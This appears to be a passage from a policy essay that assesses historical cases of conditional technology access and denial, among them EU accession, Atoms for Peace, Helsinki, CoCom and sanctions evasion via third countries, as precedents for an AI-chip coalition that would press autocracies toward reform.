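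Turkey is their clearest example of a promise of EU membership losing credibility. It became an official candidate in 1999, and after 2002 the new AKP government passed reforms that earned it membership negotiations, which began in 2005. But between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 per cent of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership whether or not Turkey met the conditions. France and Austria announced referendums on its entry, and disputes over Cyprus helped freeze about half of the negotiating chapters. Turkey's scores for democracy and the rule of law fell after their earlier rise.

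Saatcioglu argues that the AKP never believed the promise, and passed the reforms partly to please voters who wanted to join the EU. The party also wanted to protect itself, a motive that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier recognise too. The army and its allies in the state had forced an Islamist-led government from office in 1997, and the reforms weakened them. In the bargaining model's terms, compliance reduced the risk of losing power, so even a doubtful reward was enough. Once the army was no longer a threat, further reform would mostly have limited the AKP itself.

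Some governments made painful concessions when a reward was near. Croatia helped find a general wanted for war crimes when the EU made this a condition for starting negotiations, and Serbia agreed to talks with Kosovo in order to become a candidate for EU membership. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, found that membership conditions changed policies even where domestic opposition was strong, while other methods worked mainly where opposition was weak. This result is more hopeful than Vachudova's, perhaps because a government can change one policy without giving up the methods that keep it in power.

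North Macedonia's attempt to join the EU shows how those offering a benefit can make their own promise less credible. Greece blocked accession talks from 2009 because of a dispute over the country's name. The country adopted its current name in 2019 to satisfy Greece, but France then blocked the talks. When France relented, Bulgaria blocked them over history and language. Any ruler who fears that one concession will lead to demands for another can point to this case. An AI coalition that gives each member a veto over new members could create the same problem.

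### Hungary after it had joined

Hungary met the EU's conditions and joined in 2004. After 2010 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rewrote the constitution and the election rules and brought much of the media under his allies' control. The EU had already given Hungary its largest reward, membership, and had no procedure for expelling a member. It could suspend a member's voting rights, but only if all the other members agreed there was a serious and persistent breach of EU values. From 2015 Poland's government, which was following a similar course, protected Orbán.

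The Commission could still take Hungary to court for breaking EU law. When Orbán's government forced older judges to retire, legal action made it change the rule. But Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that the government compensated judges instead of reinstating them, so the damage to the courts remained.

Compliance with the EU's market rules held up much better. Most of the new members broke these rules less often than the old ones, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier admit their model did not predict. Courts could fine governments that broke the rules, and obeying them rarely threatened anyone's hold on power. Members of an AI coalition might likewise keep to its technical safety standards long after they have abandoned its limits on repression.

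In 2022 the EU began using money as leverage over Hungary. According to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026), it froze 55 per cent of the commitments for three Hungarian development programmes and restricted many universities' access to its student exchange and research schemes. It also withheld Covid-19 recovery money. Orbán made some concessions, including a 2023 law that strengthened the courts' independence. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen funds, the day before a summit at which he could have vetoed EU membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied that the release was connected to the summit, but the European Parliament sued over the decision.

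In April 2026 Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that eight in ten Hungarians had voted, the highest turnout since the end of communism, according to the Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026). Magyar's government passed anti-corruption laws within months. In October the EU lifted the 2022 measures and freed €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

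The following month the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 conditions for up to €10 billion in recovery money (The Brussels Times, *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*, 2026). The steps it listed included joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and strengthening the independence of judges. The missed condition was about tax. In *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026), an account of a visit by members of the European Parliament, Freund says that the new laws largely meet the conditions but that it remains to be seen how they work in practice.

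Von der Leyen said the release of funds showed that "reforms deliver results", but it is less clear that withholding funds caused the reforms. Orbán went without billions for more than three years and kept most of the system that favoured him. Magyar had promised to get the money released, so the freeze probably gave the opposition a useful argument, as exclusion from negotiations had in Slovakia. But Hungarians were also angry about prices, corruption and public services, and it is too early to say how many votes the freeze changed.

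Both Mečiar and Orbán tilted political competition in their own favour, but voters could still remove them, so neither ran an authoritarian government by the strict definition. The EU's best results therefore come from countries that still held elections the ruler could lose, and such elections are what a sender would most want from China or a Gulf monarchy.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share its civilian uses under a new international agency. Over the following years the United States trained foreign scientists, published research on reactors, and supplied dozens of countries with small research reactors and enriched uranium to fuel them. The new agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, began work in 1957.

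The main condition of American nuclear aid was that recipients promise not to make weapons with it. Over time most also accepted safeguards, which are records, seals and inspections meant to reveal whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. The United States did not require democracy, and it supplied reactors to Francisco Franco's Spain, the Shah's Iran and apartheid South Africa. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later made the exchange a general rule, under which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and kept a right to civilian technology.

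Even the limited condition of peaceful nuclear use sometimes failed. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for little more than a promise to use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's reactor in the mid-1970s, but South Africa was already learning to enrich uranium and went on to build six bombs.

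Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help generally leads to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain the bomb. These programmes provide skills useful for building weapons, but they attract inspectors and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because it needs foreign fuel and parts. The studies measure different things, since a country can receive training or a research reactor without depending on nuclear power.

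South Korea and Taiwan are good examples of Miller's argument. In the mid-1970s, both were dictatorships seeking equipment to extract plutonium. Both backed down when the United States threatened to end its help with their power reactors, but they remained dictatorships for another decade. These may be the closest precedents for successfully using access to AI as leverage, because in each case a friendly autocracy depended on a continuing supply of advanced technology and the supplier had one limited demand. However, both governments also relied on American military protection, so the technology was not the only source of pressure.

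If AI access followed this model, a Gulf monarchy might agree not to use American chips for weapons or surveillance and let inspectors verify this. Such an agreement would be worth having, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what a data centre's chips are doing than to weigh uranium.

### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every other European state signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet government wanted the West to accept the borders drawn in Europe after the Second World War. The Act declared those borders inviolable but allowed them to change by peaceful agreement, and the United States still refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. In exchange for the declaration, the Soviet Union and its allies promised to respect human rights, help divided families reunite, and allow more travel and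 information across borders.

The Soviet government received its benefit on the day it signed, and the agreement contained no penalty for breaking the other promises. In his memoirs, Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that the human rights clauses alarmed some Soviet leaders. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house.

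For several years Gromyko seemed right. Soviet newspapers had printed the full text of the agreement, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to record violations of it. Activists formed similar groups elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and in Czechoslovakia the signatories of Charter 77 cited the agreement against their own government. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. By 1982 the authorities had jailed or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that it disbanded. But the agreement also provided for follow-up conferences, where Western governments repeatedly raised these cases.

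Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the agreement helped end communist rule by giving dissidents a standard their governments had publicly accepted and by making human rights a normal subject of diplomacy. Its effect is hard to separate from other causes. The Soviet economy was failing, Poland's Solidarity movement grew out of strikes over prices and working conditions, and Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send troops to save his allies in 1989. Helsinki may have influenced some of the people who made these choices, but the change came 14 years after the agreement, and the dissidents who used it suffered greatly for it.

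The Soviet leaders signed because they thought the promises would have no consequences for them. Today's rulers know the Soviet leaders were wrong, and one who joined an AI coalition could publish the news about chips but leave out the clauses on repression.

### China in the World Trade Organization

China joined the WTO in December 2001 after 15 years of negotiations. It agreed to cut tariffs, open many industries to foreign companies and change its commercial laws. None of its commitments concerned elections, censorship or political prisoners.

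The United States also gave up a means of pressure in 2000, when Congress voted to end the yearly review of China's trade status. President Clinton had failed to use the review effectively in 1994. China already received normal American tariff rates, so it mainly gained the assurance that it would keep them.

Clinton said in March 2000 that greater economic freedom would lead Chinese people to demand more say in how they were governed. He joked that trying to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Supporters of this view, often called the engagement thesis, expected trade, private business and foreign contacts to loosen the Communist Party's control without formal political conditions.

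China's exports rose from about $270 billion in 2001 to more than $1.2 trillion in 2007. Many people gained more freedom to choose a job, start a business or travel, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power and learned to censor the internet. After Xi Jinping became its leader in 2012, the party tightened its control over lawyers, universities and the press. Growth had given the government more money for the police and a record of success to show the public.

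Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former American officials, wrote in *The China Reckoning* (2018) that American policy had repeatedly overestimated its ability to change China. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston replied in 2019 that most officials who supported engagement had never promised democracy, and that the policy had achieved some of its economic and diplomatic aims. Johnston's point about the officials is fair, but the hope of political change did help win support for the policy. Nobody can know how China would be governed if it had stayed outside the WTO, since a poorer China might have had a weaker ruling party or a more brutal one.

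The case is still poor evidence for Corr's plan, in which AI-enhanced goods would come first and pressure for democracy would grow afterwards. AI may help people get around censorship more than the early internet did, but it also helps governments censor more effectively.

### Timing, withdrawal and the ruler's survival

| Case | When did the benefit come? | Could the sender withdraw it? | Could the rulers survive compliance? | Political result |
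|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia before entry | After reform | Yes, by refusing entry | Doubtful for Mečiar | Reform after voters replaced him |
| Turkey | After reform, but entry grew less likely | Yes | Yes at first | Reform, then reversal |
| Belarus, 2010 | After a fair election | Yes | Doubtful | Refusal and a crackdown |
| Hungary after entry | Before the backsliding | Only some of the money | Doubtful for Orbán | Reform after voters replaced him |
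| Atoms for Peace | Before or alongside safeguards | Fuel and parts, but not knowledge | Yes | None required |
| Helsinki | At signing | Hardly | They thought so | Slow help to dissidents |
| China in the WTO | Before any political change | Not easily | Yes, with no political demand | Continued one-party rule |

An AI coalition could avoid the EU's mistake of giving Hungary its main reward permanently. By renting out computing or hosting its models, the coalition could keep checking a member's conduct and cut off access if the member broke the rules. To keep its own promise credible, it would need to publish its conditions and limit individual vetoes, so that members could not add new demands as EU members did with North Macedonia.

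The part that voters played would be much harder to reproduce. Most people in the applicant countries wanted to join the EU, and politicians could win office by promising membership. Citizens of an autocracy have no such vote. In these cases, rulers were far more willing to accept inspections, release prisoners or weaken their rivals than to risk losing office.

Conditions on AI access are more likely to bring political change in countries where elections are unfair but the opposition can still win. They could also help a newly elected government pass reforms it already wants, as EU money did in Hungary in 2026.

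## What Cold War technology denial achieved

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from communist governments. Computers were among the goods they controlled most tightly. CoCom is the closest precedent for withholding AI chips.

People who cite Cold War technology denial as a success may mean that the controls slowed Soviet technology, made the Soviet military spend more, or brought about political reform. The evidence is fairly good for slower technology, thinner for higher military spending, and weakest for reform.

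### How CoCom worked

According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), CoCom was based on what was probably a gentlemen's agreement, which a few Western governments reached in secret in November 1949. There was no treaty. West Germany joined in 1950 and Japan in 1953. Members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, and CoCom had no power to punish them.

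Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with civilian and military uses. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which included computers. Members agreed not to sell that list's most sensitive items without permission, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request an exception. Every CoCom member had to agree, and they usually did. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. A government could override a refusal by citing its national interest, but governments did this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, they avoided submitting awkward cases to CoCom.

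At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid, and the allies wanted to trade more. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958.

The allies still found CoCom useful, partly because hardly anyone outside government paid attention to it. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal organisation would probably collapse, since parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly. An AI coalition that published its conditions would lose this protection, because voters and companies in every member country could attack those conditions.

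### Which computers the West would sell

In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. Soviet courts had just sentenced two well-known dissidents, Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, and Carter wanted to show that such trials would have consequences. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French company. Ginzburg left the Soviet Union that month, in a prisoner exchange that returned two Soviet spies. Shcharansky remained in prison until 1986.

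This is a rare case of a government withholding a computer because of political prisoners. The demand was modest, but one computer was worth little to the Soviet leadership, and an American ally could supply another. West German officials complained that licences should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union, so Washington could not count on its allies to block sales by their own companies.

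Most decisions on computer sales depended on what the machine could do and who would use it. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) traces sales to Beijing using archives in several countries. *Time* reported on a $13 million computer that Washington kept from Moscow.

| Computer | Intended user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Burroughs B-7700 | China | Washington refused in 1975 |
| Control Data Cyber 172 | Chinese oil explorers | Washington agreed in 1976; the machine arrived in 1979 |
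| Control Data Cyber 76 | Soviet weather service | Washington refused in 1977 |
| Sperry-Univac machine | TASS | Washington refused in 1978 and relented in 1979 |
| IBM 370/138 | A factory in Shenyang, China | CoCom agreed; IBM shipped it in 1980 |

The Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated as the B-7700, but it would process only seismic data from offshore oil exploration, so American officials thought it less likely to be used for weapons research. China accepted a Control Data technician on site for 18 months but did not give the technician unrestricted access to the machine. Inspectors of AI data centres could face similar limits.

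### Why the Soviet Union fell behind

Soviet engineers designed impressive computers of their own in the 1950s. In the 1960s their government decided instead to follow the design of IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines announced in 1964. The official history dates this decision to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, writes that a senior official leaked it about ten years before the article appeared. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis, treats a government resolution of 1967 as the turning point.

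The Soviet Union and its allies copied a proven design to build their Ryad computers. They hoped to save time and money and to use the large stock of software that already existed for that design. But the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found the project at least three years behind schedule.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that Ryad's designers, who copied IBM computers, got more help from IBM's technical documents, some public and some proprietary, than from IBM hardware. An East German Ryad model ran an IBM operating system without changes, but Hungarian users failed to get an IBM program to run on a Soviet model. Soviet customers also received poor maintenance and software support. Export controls on machines could do little to stop the spread of manuals, just as a chip ban does little to stop the spread of AI models that anyone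 can download.

The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, about seven years after the IBM machines they followed. The CIA put the general lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It predicted that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines like Western ones of the early 1970s, which implies a gap of around 15 years.

Later estimates of the Soviet lag varied with what analysts compared. A 1983 intelligence estimate in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall, but up to 15 years behind the United States in some important areas of computing. CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the lag in computer hardware at four to ten years. These figures can't establish a precise trend, but they don't suggest that the Soviet Union was catching up.

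Export controls were one reason the Soviet Union had trouble making modern computers. The CIA had credited them with keeping the technology out of Soviet hands. In 1985 Moscow wanted to buy a complete Western factory for personal computers, and the CIA called CoCom's rules a major obstacle because the factory would include equipment for making fast microprocessors. Moscow could have imported finished computers, but it was short of foreign currency and feared that imports would stifle its own industry.

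The Soviet economy was another. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes factories that sacrificed quality to meet production quotas, managers who gained little by taking risks on new technology, and design institutes whose products sometimes had to be redesigned before a factory could make them. Free trade in computers would not have fixed these problems.

Cappiello argues that policies on both sides widened the gap. By copying IBM, the Soviet government made its progress depend on its adversaries and abandoned much original work at home. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the Soviet radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." The 1967 resolution came within months of an American decision to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe, so Soviet planners gave up on their own designs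 as foreign technology was becoming easier to get. A complete embargo might have kept them working independently, though Cappiello doubts they could have caught up that way either.

The controls probably account for part of the Soviet delay, especially in chipmaking, but nobody has separated their effect from the delay the Soviet Union caused itself.

### What the controls cost each side

The best evidence on Soviet efforts to get around the controls came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he handed over thousands of documents about the collection of Western technology.

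The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 study by an American expert panel, uses figures from those documents. Some form of export control covered about 70 per cent of the Western items the Soviets sought and obtained. But the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year, and intelligence sources believed they paid at least twice the market price for illegal purchases. The panel concluded that controls slowed Soviet buyers and raised their costs but rarely stopped a determined effort completely.

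In 1985 Pentagon experts studied 79 refused licence applications. They estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year for 13 years, and that NATO would have had to spend about as much to counter the resulting improvements in Soviet weapons. The National Academies panel was sceptical because the Pentagon had not checked whether the Soviets could have got the technology elsewhere or could have used it. The panel also found no support in the Pentagon's report for a widely quoted claim that the whole Soviet acquisition programme would cost the West $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

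Even $1 billion a year was small compared with the Soviet military effort, which American analysts valued at more than $200 billion a year. But the estimate covered only a sample of refused sales and left out sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

A single evasion could matter a great deal. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* calls the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair the main technology scandal of the Cold War. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. The exporters got Japanese permission by describing the machines as a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the story became public in 1987. In 1988 the US Congress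 barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

Quieter submarines are harder to find, so the sale may have forced Western navies to spend much more on tracking them. But Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, had helped reveal how easily the United States could hear them. The machines probably made the submarines quieter sooner.

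The controls also cost Western companies money. *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, which the economist William Finan wrote for the National Academies panel, put the cost to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to communist countries only $1.4 billion. Washington claimed authority over the resale of American goods, even as parts inside foreign products, so some customers in friendly countries bought elsewhere.

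Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the 1987 study, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Finan considered the estimate conservative because it left out long-term effects. But the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* says that lost sales usually exaggerate the cost to an economy. That cost is the lost benefit from trade, which is most often only a fraction of the sales.

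A later National Academies report, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), attributed the economic damage from export controls almost entirely to rules that the United States applied alone. It found no good estimate of the cost to computer companies. If all members of an AI coalition applied the same rules, they would lose fewer customers to one another, though a supplier outside the coalition could still win those customers.

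### The pipeline dispute

CoCom restricted exports without asking communist governments to change how they ruled, but the United States asked for such changes in December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law and arrested thousands of members of the Solidarity trade union. President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible. He banned exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and called for an end to martial law, the release of prisoners and new talks with Solidarity.

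The ban threatened a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers had contracts to supply its turbines, which used General Electric designs and parts. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that built American designs under licence.

America's closest allies refused to comply. The pipeline would bring them jobs and gas, and they resented an American president cancelling European contracts while American farmers went on selling grain to Moscow. The French government ordered a subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser to deliver its compressors. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, which was usually close to Reagan, told the Scottish turbine maker John Brown to honour its contract. Washington punished the companies by cutting them off from American technology.

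Reagan lifted the measures in November 1982. He said the allies had agreed on a stronger common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied it was part of any agreement. Poland was still under martial law, which lasted until the following July, and Solidarity stayed illegal until 1989. Gas began to flow through the new pipeline to Western Europe in 1984.

This was a badly designed test of coercion, because the United States punished Moscow for decisions that the Polish government had formally taken and tried to withhold technology that its allies were determined to sell. The dispute is still a warning, because the United States also claims authority over foreign factories through its chip controls. Such a claim works much better when the factory's own government supports or at least tolerates it.

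Separate American sanctions on Poland, which mostly restricted credit and trade, achieved somewhat more. Washington eased them in stages and lifted the last in February 1987, after Poland freed almost all its political prisoners. Poland had large foreign debts and badly needed new loans. Its rulers could also free the prisoners without giving up power.

### Did the CIA blow up a pipeline?

According to a popular story, the United States also attacked Soviet pipelines with faulty software. The spying behind the story is well documented. President Mitterrand of France told Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981, and the documents Vetrov copied listed the technology Soviet agents were trying to obtain.

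Gus Weiss, an official on Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed using the list to feed the Soviets defective goods. According to Gong, Weiss had led a government group in 1973 that studied how to sell computers to China safely. In a 1996 article for a CIA journal, Weiss wrote that altered chips had reached Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines had gone into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans had disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

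The account of the explosion comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, another former official on the council, who wrote that sabotaged control software caused a huge blast on a Siberian pipeline in the summer of 1982. No public record from the time confirms this. A retired KGB officer from the region remembered only a smaller explosion that April, which he blamed on poor construction. The pipeline to Western Europe was also still unfinished that summer.

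Weiss took part in the deception, so his account deserves some weight, but there is little independent evidence of how much damage the deception did. The explosion Reed described should not count as an achievement of technology denial unless better evidence appears.

### Did falling behind bring reform?

Some Soviet leaders worried about the technology gap. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recounted a 1983 conversation with Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff. Ogarkov told him that modern weapons depended on computers and that the Soviet Union could not make computers widely available to its people. He thought catching up would take an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

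After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, he singled out microelectronics, computers, telecommunications and automated machine tools to revive the economy and narrow the technology gap with the West, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987). Cappiello concludes that the gap deepened economic stagnation in Eastern Europe and hastened the collapse of communism. In 2000, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued more broadly that Soviet decline, together with isolation from companies that by then spread production across many countries, made the old foreign policy too expensive to continue.

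The best argument that denial helped bring political change is that export controls made Soviet weapons and factories more backward, and this backwardness persuaded leaders that the system had to change. If both claims are true, the controls contributed to reform without any bargain.

But a government that falls behind can respond without political reform. Gorbachev first invested more in machinery and demanded better discipline, and he turned to serious political reform only when the results disappointed him. East Germany faced the same export controls and spent billions of marks on its own microelectronics. In September 1988 it celebrated a one-megabit memory chip, while its leaders still rejected Gorbachev's political reforms.

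Soviet officials also disagreed about whether computers threatened them. The CIA (1985) reported fears that people could use computers against the regime, but the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* found the Soviets confident that they could spread information technology without losing control. If that confidence was typical, many leaders saw catching up as a way to preserve the political system.

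Historians offer several rival explanations for Soviet reform. Archie Brown stresses the role of Gorbachev, whose ideas and willingness to avoid force set him apart from other possible leaders. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic policy after the Soviet collapse, stressed the fall in oil prices, which more than halved in 1986 and left Moscow short of money for grain imports. Others point to the failures of central planning, the war in Afghanistan, or the national movements that grew once the government relaxed its controls.

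These causes could have worked together, and the technology gap may have strengthened the case for reform inside the leadership. Showing that export controls were decisive is much harder. They had existed for more than 35 years when Gorbachev took office, and earlier leaders had lived with them. The gap had grown steadily, which could explain why Soviet leaders became alarmed in the 1980s. But central planning was also widening the gap, so even proof that it caused reform would not show how much CoCom contributed.

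Moscow also had no clear way to earn relief through political reform. An essay in the files of the American computer scientist John McCarthy, *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), suggested that the United States and its allies set terms for much greater access and persuade Moscow that the terms were worth accepting. CoCom's practice, however, was to drop restrictions on a particular technology after about five years on average, whatever the Soviet Union did in the meantime.

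Relief from technology controls came after the political change. According to the National Academies, CoCom agreed in June 1990 to special treatment in limited areas for Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, where communist rule had just ended. Other countries could eventually receive broader treatment if they posed less of a strategic threat and protected imported technology from misuse, neither of which required an election.

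### China with and without favoured access

China is a useful comparison because Western governments loosened and tightened their controls while the same party stayed in power. They restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union until 1957, and CoCom later brought back stricter treatment in some areas, including computers. President Nixon ended the general American trade embargo in 1971. Gong describes how Japanese, British and French companies then competed for Chinese orders while their governments pressed Washington to relax CoCom's rules.

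In 1979 the United States began to favour China over the Soviet Union. In August, Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that Washington would ease controls on several advanced technologies. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December persuaded CoCom's other members to support the change. American officials wanted a stronger partner against Moscow and did not ask for political reform. Two months after Mondale's visit, a Chinese court sentenced the dissident Wei Jingsheng to 15 years in prison.

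By 1981, computers accounted for 41 per cent of American export licences for China. In 1985 CoCom allowed its members to sell China many goods without the full review that sales to other communist countries required.

In that decade, Chinese farmers and businesses gained more freedom, villages began to elect local committees, and senior officials discussed separating the party from the government. Most of these changes grew out of the leadership's reaction to the disasters of Mao's rule, and the economic reforms began before CoCom's main concessions. Foreign technology and contacts may have helped the reformers, but the party still punished people who challenged its monopoly on power. In June 1989, troops killed hundreds, possibly many more, while suppressing protests in Beijing.

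The United States and the European Community stopped arms sales to China. Congress also restricted exports of police equipment, satellites and nuclear technology, and told the president to oppose further relaxation of CoCom's rules for China. Ordinary trade and many sales of civilian technology continued.

Beijing made a few gestures over the following year. It lifted martial law in the capital in January 1990, released several hundred detainees, and in June let the physicist Fang Lizhi, who had sheltered in the American embassy for a year, go abroad. At the time China was also trying to keep normal American tariffs and regain loans from Japan and the World Bank. Those benefits were probably worth more to it than the technology it had lost.

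CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Washington allowed many more computer sales to China in the 1990s, while the arms embargoes stayed in place. China's leaders made no move towards competitive national elections under the restrictions of the early 1990s or during the easier trade that followed. They had discussed political reform most openly, before ending that discussion themselves, in the late 1980s, when Western governments treated China as a favoured customer.

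## How denied goods arrive through third countries

When a government loses one supplier, it looks for another, and someone is usually willing to sell. In *Busted Sanctions*, a study of more than 60 years of American sanctions, the political scientist Bryan Early argues that this is the main reason sanctions fail so often. He calls the countries that help a target "sanctions busters". They can supply much of a target's replacement share, the part of the denied benefit that it obtains anyway.

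### Profit and politics

Some sanctions busters trade for profit, as merchants in the United Arab Emirates did when they sold Iran what American companies could not. Others give aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did to Cuba. Because trade is profitable, it doesn't depend on a patron's willingness to keep paying, as aid does. Trade can also grow without any government deciding to defy Washington, because many separate merchants respond to the same high prices.

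Early finds that both trade and aid did a great deal to undermine American sanctions. His 2014 summary of the research, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound), concludes that sanctions rarely succeed once the target has significant support from other countries. The link between outside support and failed sanctions may look stronger than it is, because a ruler determined to resist holds out longer and has more time to find new suppliers. But outside supplies very likely make some difference.

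Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (2009) examined 77 sanctions cases between 1950 and 1990 and found that close allies of the country imposing sanctions (the sender) were more likely than other countries to bust them. Allies can use the alliance as cover because the sender hesitates to punish them. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a chapter of an online book, quotes Early's later conclusion that "the allies whose support is most important tend to sanctions bust." He names Britain, Canada and Japan as countries likely to do so through trade, and expects rich adversaries of the United States, such as China, to do so through aid.

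When China is the target, it does not need a patron, because it gets banned chips mainly from people seeking profit. But China could act as patron to a small autocracy that had lost access to American AI, and stopping smugglers would not prevent that.

### Russia's imports after 2022

Western governments restricted a wide range of exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) used monthly export records for detailed product categories and found that direct sales from the European Union to Russia fell sharply, while EU sales to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods cross the union's internal borders with few checks.

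Some of the extra goods probably stayed in the countries listed on the paperwork, since many Russians and Russian businesses had moved there. The trade press also reported a sharp rise in exports from Georgia, which lies on the road from Turkey and Armenia to Russia. GTR's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs* quotes the researchers' view that many goods may have gone on to Russian buyers, "not necessarily with the knowledge of the western exporter".

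Other goods may never have reached the country named on the export form. Researchers look for them with mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports. Suppose Germany records €10 million of machine exports to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyzstan records only €4 million of machine imports from Germany. Some of the €6 million gap could have innocent causes, such as the two customs services classifying the same machine differently or a shipment leaving in December and arriving in January. But if the gap opens just after sanctions begin, and mostly in sanctioned products, the most likely explanation is that trucks crossing Russia unloaded there. A later version of the study by Chupilkin and colleagues calls these goods "lost in transit" and treats such diversion as a separate way of evading sanctions from resale by a middleman.

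Mirror statistics don't reveal a false description of goods if both customs services accept it, because their records then match. Javorcik (2023) noticed that trade had also grown in goods that closely resembled sanctioned ones, which suggests that some exporters were describing forbidden products as permitted ones.

Turkey, China, India, the Emirates and Hong Kong had not joined the Western sanctions, so their companies could often trade with Russia openly. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, found that Turkey, China and India sold more to Russia directly and much more to Central Asia, according to IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*. Hong Kong and the Emirates became important for electronics, which are small, valuable and easy to ship onward.

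In early 2023, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development said that evasion through Russia's neighbours was limited in scale (Usov, *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*). The banking association also found that rerouted Western exports replaced only part of the direct sales that Russia had lost. But these totals are a poor guide to military effect, because a missile needs only a handful of foreign chips. A route that carries a small share of Russia's old imports can therefore supply most of what an arms factory requires.

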